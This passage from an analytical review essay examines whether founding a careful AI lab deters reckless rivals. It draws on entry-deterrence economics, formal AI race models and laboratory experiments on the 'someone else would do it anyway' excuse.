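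Suppose being first is worth 60 before costs. Building costs 100 today, and that cost falls by 10 a year until it reaches 20 in year 8. The firm that goes second nets 10. A firm that was sure of being first would wait until year 8 and net 40. But its rival would rather build in year 7 and net 30 than go second and net 10, so the first firm has to build before year 7.

| Year in which the first firm builds | Cost | Gain from being first | Gain from being second |
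|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The race to enter earlier stops at year 5, when being first is no better than being second. By then the technology has arrived three years early, and the leader has lost three-quarters of its gain. This can happen without either firm being reckless. In the accounting formula, the early arrival is harm from acceleration, and the wish to preempt causes it directly, whether or not anyone is displaced.

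The lost profit also matters because a careful lab may be counting on it to pay for safety research or for a pause. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) finds an extreme case in which one firm makes every adoption but earns nothing overall because it has to move so early each time. This happens when two firms compete fiercely on price, and need not happen in other markets. *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that doesn't fix in advance who goes first, and also finds that the threat of preemption leads to premature entry and wastes profits.

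Fudenberg and Tirole show that the rush isn't inevitable. If the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, and neither has a reason to adopt earlier. They also find that the exact equality of gains holds for two firms but not for larger groups. In a model by Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, one firm enters early with a poor product while the other keeps developing and later earns more with a better one. A careful founder might therefore do better by arriving second, if the early product isn't the dangerous one.

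### Taking business or enlarging it

A firm that enters a market without keeping anyone out may still reduce its rivals' sales. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this effect "business stealing". When a third firm enters the invented market, it sells 3 units, and the first two cut back from 4 units each to 3. Total sales rise by only 1 unit, because the other 2 units the new firm sells come from its rivals.

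Mankiw and Whinston treat this as a source of waste, because the newcomer pays to set up largely in order to sell what others would have sold anyway. In a market like the invented one with a set-up cost of 2.25, society would benefit most from three firms, but seven enter. Their calculation counts extra output as good for buyers and leaves out any harm the product does to others. A founder who wants to displace worse actors has the opposite preferences, since the founder enters in order to take business from them and is concerned about the new business that entry creates.

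The same arithmetic gives a replacement rate. If one of the three firms left, the other two would make up two-thirds of its output. With N equal firms in this market, the rate is 1 − 1/N, which is 50 percent for two firms and 90 percent for ten. When a tenth firm enters, 90 percent of its sales replace sales its competitors would have made, so a high replacement rate doesn't rule out displacement.

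But the displacement is spread evenly across the other nine firms, careful and reckless alike, and each shrinks by only about 9 percent. That helps if harm rises steadily with sales, as it might with fraud or bad advice. It helps much less if the danger is that the worst lab will train one catastrophic model, because a lab 9 percent smaller can probably still train it.

A firm's entry can also expand its rivals' business. An AI lab might do this by publishing its methods or by showing investors that customers will pay. A respected safety test might do it by making buyers more comfortable with AI in general. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) confirm in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* that when firms expand one another's business, fewer enter than would be best for society. That conclusion also assumes a harmless product. If the product is dangerous, a careful entrant that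 expands its rivals' business helps the firms it hoped to hold back.

### Which niches meet the conditions

Together, the models imply that entering first is likely to deter a rival only when the niche has limited room, the first entrant has made a sunk commitment, leaving would be expensive for that entrant, and the rival decides whether to enter based on profit. AI niches meet these conditions to different degrees.

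| Niche | Limited room | Sunk commitment | High exit cost | Rival responds to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | weak: several labs already compete | mixed: past training is sunk, but others would buy or rent the chips | high for a firm with one product, lower for one with many | investors do; states and believers may not |
| Evaluation organisation | weak, unless a regulator or major buyer names one tester | low: mostly staff and software | low, apart from reputation | commercial testers do |
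| Standards body | strong once many firms use one standard | high for firms that have rebuilt their processes around it | high for those firms, low for the body | industry bodies follow their members' costs |
| Research venue | weak overall, stronger for the top place in a field | reputation, which takes years to build | moderate | publishers do; scholars mostly want prestige |

Standards come closest to the hypothetical niche with room for only one entrant. The firms that adopt a standard provide most of its protection, because they have trained staff and changed their products to meet it and are reluctant to do so again. A standards body therefore has to persuade firms to adopt its standard, since it can't create this protection on its own by spending money early. A body with laxer requirements may find it easier to persuade them.

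The capacity in Dixit's model deters a rival because it is still there when the rival arrives. Frontier labs also have large sunk costs, but a training run does little to deter rivals because the AI model it produces soon becomes outdated.

### Entrants and rivals who don't follow profit

These models all assume that firms want profit. A nonprofit entrant can be a stronger deterrent than they suggest, because it may stay when a company would leave. In the invented market, a nonprofit that sold at cost would charge 3 per unit. No rival could make a profit at that price, so even the niche with room for three would attract no profit-seeking firm. For this to work, donors would have to cover the set-up cost, and rivals would have to believe that the money would last.

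Selling at cost also raises total sales to 12 units, twice what a single profit-seeking firm would sell. This is good if the nonprofit runs a journal or offers free safety tests. But if it trains frontier models, it keeps worse firms out by doing more of the risky activity itself. Frontier training is so expensive that a nonprofit will probably need investors, who may want to leave when profits fall.

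Some rivals also want more than profit. Let B be the amount a rival would pay to be in the field for reasons of ideology, prestige or national security. It enters if its expected profit plus B exceeds the set-up cost. In the niche with room for one, where the rival would earn 16 and pay 20, it enters if B is above 4. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI would pay far more. The first entrant may also increase B if its progress alarms the government it wanted to keep out.

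This creates a problem for founders who justify entry by citing a fanatical competitor or a hostile state. The more convincingly they describe such a rival, the less reason there is to think a crowded market would keep it away. A reckless company that mainly wants money fits the models better. A company run by a believer but funded by outsiders falls in between, since its investors may refuse to fund a lab they expect to lose money, whatever its founder wants.

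## Models of AI races with an added competitor

In models of market entry, a new competitor threatens profits. In models of AI races, one lab's mistake can also ruin everybody, so a new lab can change the total danger without displacing anyone. Most of these models add another lab of the same kind, and fewer add one that is more careful than the others, which is the case a founder has in mind.

### Cutting safety to win

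*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that many later ones start from. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

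A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same set-up, including the enmity term, to study a pledge by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less bad.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − d. It gains by doing this only if s − d is more than (1 − e)s, which is what it gets if the leader wins, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses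 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent.

More teams make a large lead less likely. In one example, enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 4.

| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 32% |
| 4 | 0% | 39% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |

Knowing where rivals stand raises the risk because safety can't go above 1. A leader who learns that it is far ahead has little room to become safer, while one who learns that a rival is close will cut safety sharply. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, which makes skill matter less and risk-taking matter more, even two fully informed teams face a 67 percent risk. *Racing to the Precipice* reports more generally that more teams, more enmity and more information can each increase the danger.

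Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same motives, but their model can easily include a careful team. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 3 and 2.6 and enmity is 1, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A third team that always chooses full safety then joins the race.

| Newcomer's capability | Newcomer's score | Old leader's response | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.2 | carries on as before | 60% |
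| 3.8 | 2.8 | cuts safety to just under 0.2 and wins | 80% |
| 4.2 | 3.2 | can't win | 0% |

The newcomer removes the danger if it is good enough to win at full safety, but increases it if it falls slightly short, because the old leader then gives up half its remaining safety to stay ahead.

### A shared hazard and a prize for speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models the "takeoff period" between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

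Faster research brings a lab to the end of takeoff sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain. Let V be the hazard that one more month of delay removes. If a common rule sets one pace for everybody, the labs jointly accept the extra month when V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. A lab that is racing accepts it only when

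**V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π**

Here N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own 1/N share of the hazard it adds. The second term is the reward for getting ahead of the others. With three labs, r of 0.25 percent, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, a racing lab will wait a month only if that removes about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule.

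In the model, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule shared by all three would cut that research to 0.06 percent of computing power, lengthen takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule could delay takeoff by only a year, the chance would be 47 percent.

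These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on research. Only the results under the common rule come from the model.

Gan then changes the number of labs.

| Racing labs | Share spent on research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
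| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

This table assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given pace. Each lab therefore becomes less dangerous when another enters, and all of the increase in risk comes from labs racing harder. Gan proves that, under this assumption, an extra lab never makes the others slow down, provided that delay becomes more valuable as labs go faster.

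It may be more natural to assume that each lab carries its own fixed amount of danger. Adding labs then has a less regular effect on speed, because the prize is spread over more contestants. In Gan's formula for this case, each of five labs requires the same benefit from a month's delay as each of two labs would, so each goes at the same pace. Total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases because there are five sources of danger instead of two. Those cases stop at five labs and don't prove that risk always rises.

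### More labs, opposite answers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The industry's total resources are fixed, and when more firms share them, a larger share goes to speed. A fixed total fits the case of a founder who hires staff and rents chips that other labs would have used. A founder who brings in new money also increases the total, and in the model more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources can still lower the danger if there are few firms, because each firm then has more to devote to safety too.

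When there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning is close to the preemption argument.

Yet one of the same economists had shown a year earlier that extra competitors can make everyone more cautious. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions give a player a stronger product, but loosening them past an unknown point causes a catastrophe. The danger depends only on the least restrained player, so an extra player adds no separate risk.

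With many competitors, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others die. In Polborn's numerical example, each player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. The parameter α measures how much the outcome of the contest depends on who has the stronger product.

| Players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
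|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

These figures describe the best equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be totally reckless, and this is the only one if α is high enough. Adding players improves the outcome only if players don't value victory more than they fear catastrophe.

Polborn's model offers little reassurance to founders who plan to be careful. Once a rival has loosened its restrictions further, a careful player can match it without adding danger, and doing so raises its chance of winning. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. The result changes somewhat if taking the risk also costs money, because a player who cares much less about winning may then keep tighter restrictions.

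### Two firms watching each other

Labs can also respond to their rivals over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm can develop AI at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits, which gives the two selfish firms a reason to hold back.

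Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the state of safety is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, the firms may settle into either racing or a safe pace. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

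In one example from the middle range, a leader can slow down while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. Slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival also slows once the two are level. Firms also find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their latest models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other notices.

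In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing the technology cannot restart. They find that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a firm without a serious rival would, but no further than a definite limit. With one set of their example values, the firm without a serious rival would stop after running a 44 percent risk of disaster, while two competing firms could go on until the risk reached 78 percent.

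If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium of this version. Founders who justify entry by saying that rivals will never stop may be right. But if the rivals come to believe the same of the founders, the model predicts the race the founders feared.

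These results depend on a firm being able to reduce the danger by slowing down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the same catastrophe term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of their decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not discourage racing.

### Adding a careful lab or replacing a careless one

A new careful lab adds a competitor to the race. The preemption argument is often made as if the lab replaced an existing one, and this difference can determine whether its entry does any good.

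Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing labs slows down and the other two respond in their own interest. The slowdown is equivalent to replacing a racing lab with a careful one.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs slowed as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
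| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Replacing one racing lab with an almost completely restrained one lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which is a large reduction but only about a quarter of what a common rule achieves.

Interpolating between Gan's figures gives a risk of about 56 percent if only two labs race, each as dangerous as one of the three. A third lab that raced would raise the risk to 75 percent, while one that did very little research would raise it only to 57 percent. This careful third lab adds almost no risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk either, because it has so little chance of winning the prize that the other two race about as hard as they would without it.

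A moderately careful lab has more influence on its rivals, but its restraint can make them speed up. Gan finds that when all labs are nearly equal, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with what a lab would be worth anyway, and by speeding up if it isn't. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be more than 3 times that value with three labs, and more than 15 times with five.

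In Polborn's model, the effect of a newcomer depends on which lab it replaces. Suppose that one of the two players in the example with a 6.7 percent risk values victory half as much as the other. Replacing the keener player with a copy of the less keen one cuts the risk to 3.5 percent, while replacing the less keen player with an even more careful one doesn't change it. Adding a careful third player lowers the risk slightly, to 6.1 percent, and any third player no keener than the keener of the original two would have the same effect.

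The other models are less informative about this choice. Armstrong and colleagues vary the number of competitors, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, although their limit on how far the technology goes also holds for larger groups.

### When an extra careful lab helps

The best formal support for a fast, careful lab comes from models in which the danger ends once somebody finishes. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan applies a similar model to two rival countries. If the leading country adopts a ceiling on risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent, ignoring the follower. But with the follower racing, the global chance rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower has longer to cause a catastrophe before the leader finishes. A milder restriction, which makes the leader do its research with older models, raises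 the global chance to 87 percent.

A careful lab could prevent some of this harm only if it finished first and its success stopped the others from causing a catastrophe later. Armstrong and colleagues assume the second condition, since only the winner's safety matters in their model. Gan's model of competing labs counts the danger from each lab until that lab completes its own takeoff, so one lab's win doesn't protect anyone from the labs still working. Most of the disagreement about whether a careful leader helps comes from different assumptions about what the first very powerful AI could do to its competitors.

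An entrant that doesn't win might still persuade others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris describes this as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private competitors to be more cautious. Private firms can have a similar effect if they credibly commit to going slower.

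A company that depends on revenue will find it hard to make a credible safety commitment. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market in which some developers always take precautions, others never do, and each gets a share proportional to its speed. If skipping precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster, a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 40 percent of the market in every round. Gan likewise finds that labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to go at the safest common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, doesn't limit speed.

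A careful lab could also help by doing safety research that its rivals use. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If the new lab's research raised the speed of safety research, g, from 0.5 to 0.65, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and a safe pace would become possible. However, they treat g as fixed, so their model can't show whether another lab would raise it. An institute that trained no frontier models might do the same research.

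Labs would use some of the benefit of better safety research to go faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive for every lab, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Safety techniques that spread through an industry are still worth having, even though the labs lose about a quarter of the gain here by speeding up.

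A field can also have too few entrants. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms rush to deploy when being first brings an advantage, but may hold back when they can learn from a rival's experiments without running their own. In that case, an extra lab that experiments and lets others see the results could help. This argument fits frontier AI in 2026 less well than it fits a field where every firm is waiting.

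### What the assumed numbers leave open

Nobody has measured the quantities these results depend on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the difference between racing and a common rule in Gan's model shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes. Since Gan picked κ to produce that share, the model can't be evidence that the commercial prize is what makes real labs race. Labs that believed AI would do great good might spend just as much.

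Real decision-makers may also respond to things these models leave out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that early momentum was one influence on how people played, whereas the labs in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep to it.

Gan, Polborn, and Armstrong and colleagues all choose the number of competitors in advance, so their models can't show whether a founder's entry will drive a careless lab out, leave the others in place or bring in more. This is their most important gap for the preemption argument. In Gan's figures, a very careful lab that joins two racing ones barely changes the risk, but if its success attracts a third racing lab, the risk rises from about 56 percent to about 75 percent.

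## Laboratory experiments on "if I don't, someone else will"

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what happens when someone refuses, whereas a founder can only guess what rivals would do. Experimenters can therefore test whether people behave worse when refusing would change nothing. Economists have mostly tested this by offering people money to cause harm.

### Mice and donations

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the gassing of healthy young mice. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and each person chose without knowing what the others chose. If even one person agreed, all eight of the group's mice died, so refusing saved them only if the other seven people refused too.

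Among the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent agreed, compared with 58.6 percent in the groups. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the samples are so small that the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the observed difference.

Every group killed its mice, mostly because the rules required only one willing member. If group members had agreed at the same 46 percent rate as people deciding alone, fewer than one group in a hundred would have saved its mice.

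Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused, which is the chance that their own choice was decisive. People who thought this less likely agreed more often (the rank correlation was −0.54). A simple calculation explains why. Let p be the chance of being decisive, and let c be how much someone minds the deaths, measured in multiples of €10. Refusing gives up €10 and saves the mice with probability p, so a person who cares about consequences agrees when

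**c ≤ 1/p**

Someone who would pay €50 to save the mice has a c of 5. This person refuses when alone, because p is 1, but agrees once p falls to 0.2. Falk and colleagues fitted this model to their data and estimated that about 14 percent of people would refuse whatever the others did.

The fitted model also implies that only 8.9 percent of people would kill eight mice if they were deciding alone. If so, being replaceable matters far more than the 12.6-point gap suggests, since the people in groups were accepting eight deaths rather than one. But the estimate assumes that how much people care about mice is unrelated to what they expect of others, which is doubtful because people who would take the money may be more likely to expect others to take it too.

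The laboratory that bred the mice had no use for them and would have gassed them all anyway. The subjects learned this only afterwards, so it can't have affected their choices, which depended instead on what they believed would otherwise happen to the mice.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 donated. Groups of eight could have €120 donated, but only if nobody took the money. Some groups chose all at once, while in others people chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. A surprise second round followed.

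| Who decided | Took the money, round 1 | Took the money, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | almost unchanged |
| Groups choosing at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Groups choosing in turn, everyone | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Groups choosing in turn, first person only | 43.3% | 76.7% |

The gap between people deciding alone and groups choosing simultaneously is larger here than with the mice, at 18.6 points, and the evidence for it is stronger (p = 0.004). The gap also grew with experience, because more people took the money after seeing their group lose the donation once, while people deciding alone behaved much as before.

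When people chose in turn, those who went first in round 1 behaved about as well as people deciding alone. In that round, about 32 percent of people took the money while the donation was still intact, compared with 95 percent once somebody had destroyed it. The founders of an AI lab started in 2026 are in a similar position to the second group, because several other labs are already building the technology. They should therefore find the excuse much more tempting than the founders of the first lab did.

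Subjects underestimated how replaceable they were. In the donation groups that chose simultaneously, the chance that seven random others would all refuse the money was about 0.2 percent, but subjects put it far higher. Accurate beliefs would, if anything, have made them behave worse. A separate group of 87 observers, whom Falk and colleagues paid for accurate guesses, made about the same mistake, which suggests that the subjects weren't distorting their beliefs to excuse themselves.

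### Markets or replaceability?

Falk and Szech had used the same mice in a better-known 2013 paper in *Science*, where they concluded that markets erode moral values. In their two-person market, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72.2 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less, compared with 46.0 percent of people who made a single decision alone. Both papers report the same result for this comparison group, 57 of 124 people, so they almost certainly used the same group and aren't fully independent evidence.

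The conclusion soon drew objections. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called it unfounded and argued for the opposite reading of the results. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, gave a more damaging reply with new data. They noticed that the 2013 study compared ten rounds of trading with one decision made alone, so they tested all four combinations of market or no market and one round or ten, with 604 students in Zurich. Taking the money, up to 20 Swiss francs, cancelled a 60-franc donation for leprosy surgery in India.

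| Willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The original gap reappears between the top left and bottom right of the table. But with the number of rounds held constant, the market makes no significant difference. Repetition does, partly because both studies recorded each person in the ten-round treatments at the lowest price they accepted in any round, so accepting a low price once was enough to count. If each person's median price is used instead, the ten-round figures fall to about 57 percent, with or without a market, which is still higher than in one round.

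In a two-person market, however, neither trader is replaceable, because either one can save the mouse by refusing to deal. A finding that such markets do no harm is therefore weak evidence about people who expect a competitor to take their place.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested this directly. In their experiment, each trade cancelled part of a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. They compared three markets. In the first, each person could trade a single unit. In the second, everything was three times larger, so each person could trade three units, but one person's refusal could still reduce the total. In the third, each person could serve the entire market alone, so no single person's refusal could reduce the total.

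The test was what share of people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share was 16 percent in the single-unit market, 32 percent in the three-unit market, and 83 percent when anyone could serve the whole market. In that last case, total trade was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish traders would produce.

The 83 percent figure counts against the alternative explanation that a few unscrupulous people did most of the trading once nothing limited them. So does another result from Ziegler and colleagues, who found that trade was just as heavy when they ran the unrestricted market with only people whose moral preferences were close to the median.

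Ziegler and colleagues then changed people's beliefs by showing them selected information from earlier sessions. People traded more if the information suggested that more of the others were trading. This is better evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment because the experimenters altered the belief themselves. They also registered their experiments in advance. Their study provides the strongest evidence in this literature that believing they are replaceable causes people to behave worse.

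### How far norms weaken the excuse

People may resist the excuse when they know that others would condemn the act. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that subjects did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. The published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), concludes only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

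The caution looks justified, since Ziegler and colleagues found that people can hold a norm without following it. When they asked 1,022 people about taking €1 for oneself instead of donating €1.50 to UNICEF, 841 rated it socially inappropriate. Participants also disapproved of trading to about the same degree in all three markets, yet most of them traded in the market where they were replaceable.

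Nobody has shown why the norm held in one study and not in the other. One possible reason is that people see how many others ignore the norm when they trade repeatedly, but not when they make a single decision. If that is right, a norm against reckless AI development would work best before many companies had visibly broken it, and after that would need some way to penalize violations.

Norms are also less settled for AI labs than for vaccine donations. Even people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether a careful person may build it. A founder who says someone else would build it anyway is therefore closer to the case without a clear norm, where Bartling and Özdemir found the excuse more effective.

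### What observers make of replaceable people

The excuse may also persuade other people. In the experiments by Wu and Gerstenberg, participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship together. The village might have three other carpenters and three other blacksmiths who could have stepped in, but only one other tailor. Participants held a person more responsible for the ship when there were fewer possible replacements, and also when each was less likely to have been available. Across three experiments, a model based on replaceability predicted their answers better than models based only on what had actually happened.

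Every ship in these experiments was successfully built, so participants were assigning credit, and people may assign blame differently. If blame works the same way, a founder who stresses how many rivals are waiting will seem less responsible for any harm, whether or not that defence is philosophically sound. The founder would also seem to deserve less credit for making AI safer. Wu and Gerstenberg also cite earlier work in which people held those who made a decision more responsible than those who carried it out, perhaps because the latter are easier to replace. By that standard, observers would excuse an engineer more readily than a chief executive.

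### An AI race in the laboratory

Unlike the experiments above, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studied competitors trying to overtake each other. Participants from the recruitment platform Prolific played in pairs, each as the head of a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 of them.

In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

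A small advantage was worth a lot under these rules. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who always played safe would have a 6.7 percent risk of losing everything and would otherwise win the whole prize.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a set of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. In a 10 percent condition, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, players chose unsafe development more often, 64 percent of the time.

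The finding in the paper's title is weak and came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. When both players had just played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect of being further ahead was in the opposite direction.

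Another, more robust exploratory result is that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. People seem to match a reckless rival, as players do in several of the formal race models. But this is a correlation within a game where each choice depends on everything that came before.

The experiment bears only indirectly on the preemption argument. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether having a rival makes people less careful. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else.

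In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. All their results are exploratory. Over the first five rounds, humans played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. Individual humans varied widely, but most of the models used a narrow range of strategies.

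These models make poor stand-ins for founders. Prompting a model to be bold instead of cautious about risk raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on how the game works. Its answers about the rules were almost all correct, but it gave the correct next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Unsafe play didn't steadily rise or fall across races with three, four and five players, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this isn't a clean test of adding a competitor.

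### From students to founders

The excuse in these experiments is simpler than the one founders use. A student who takes €10 because the mice will die anyway helps nobody else, whereas a founder claims that entering will make the outcome less harmful. Boris Johnson made the fuller claim in 2016, when he defended British arms sales to Saudi Arabia by telling Parliament that other Western countries would take Britain's place and have fewer scruples. In the mouse, donation and vaccine experiments, nobody could do the harmful thing more carefully than the person who would otherwise do it. The experiments therefore bear on only one of the argument's four premises, the belief that someone will act anyway.

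The experiments also can't show whether someone else will build an AI system if one developer declines. Falk and colleagues made their subjects replaceable by setting a rule that one willing person was enough to bring about the outcome. Whether AI developers are replaceable in the same way depends on their rivals' money, staff and chips.

The sums in these experiments were small, and most of the subjects were students. A company's board has lawyers, more time to think and a reputation to protect, which could make the excuse less tempting, but the billions it stands to gain could make it more so. Executives know the reasoning. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud, said that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO", though he added that this didn't excuse him.

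If the effect does carry over, it will mainly influence people with scruples. In the mouse experiment, 46 percent of people agreed even when the choice was entirely theirs, so they didn't need an excuse. The additional people who agreed in groups were the reluctant ones. In AI, their counterparts are the researchers and investors who worry about the technology and might otherwise stay out. Hearing that others will build it anyway gives them a reason to join, and each one who joins makes that claim slightly more accurate. The claim wouldn't change how fast a rival without qualms builds.

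## Market data on early entry: rivals deterred and rivals attracted

Economists have studied drug makers, casinos, hamburger chains and other ordinary businesses to learn whether an early entrant can keep rivals away. Some studies find that early entry deters rivals, and others find that it attracts them.

### The rival nobody sees

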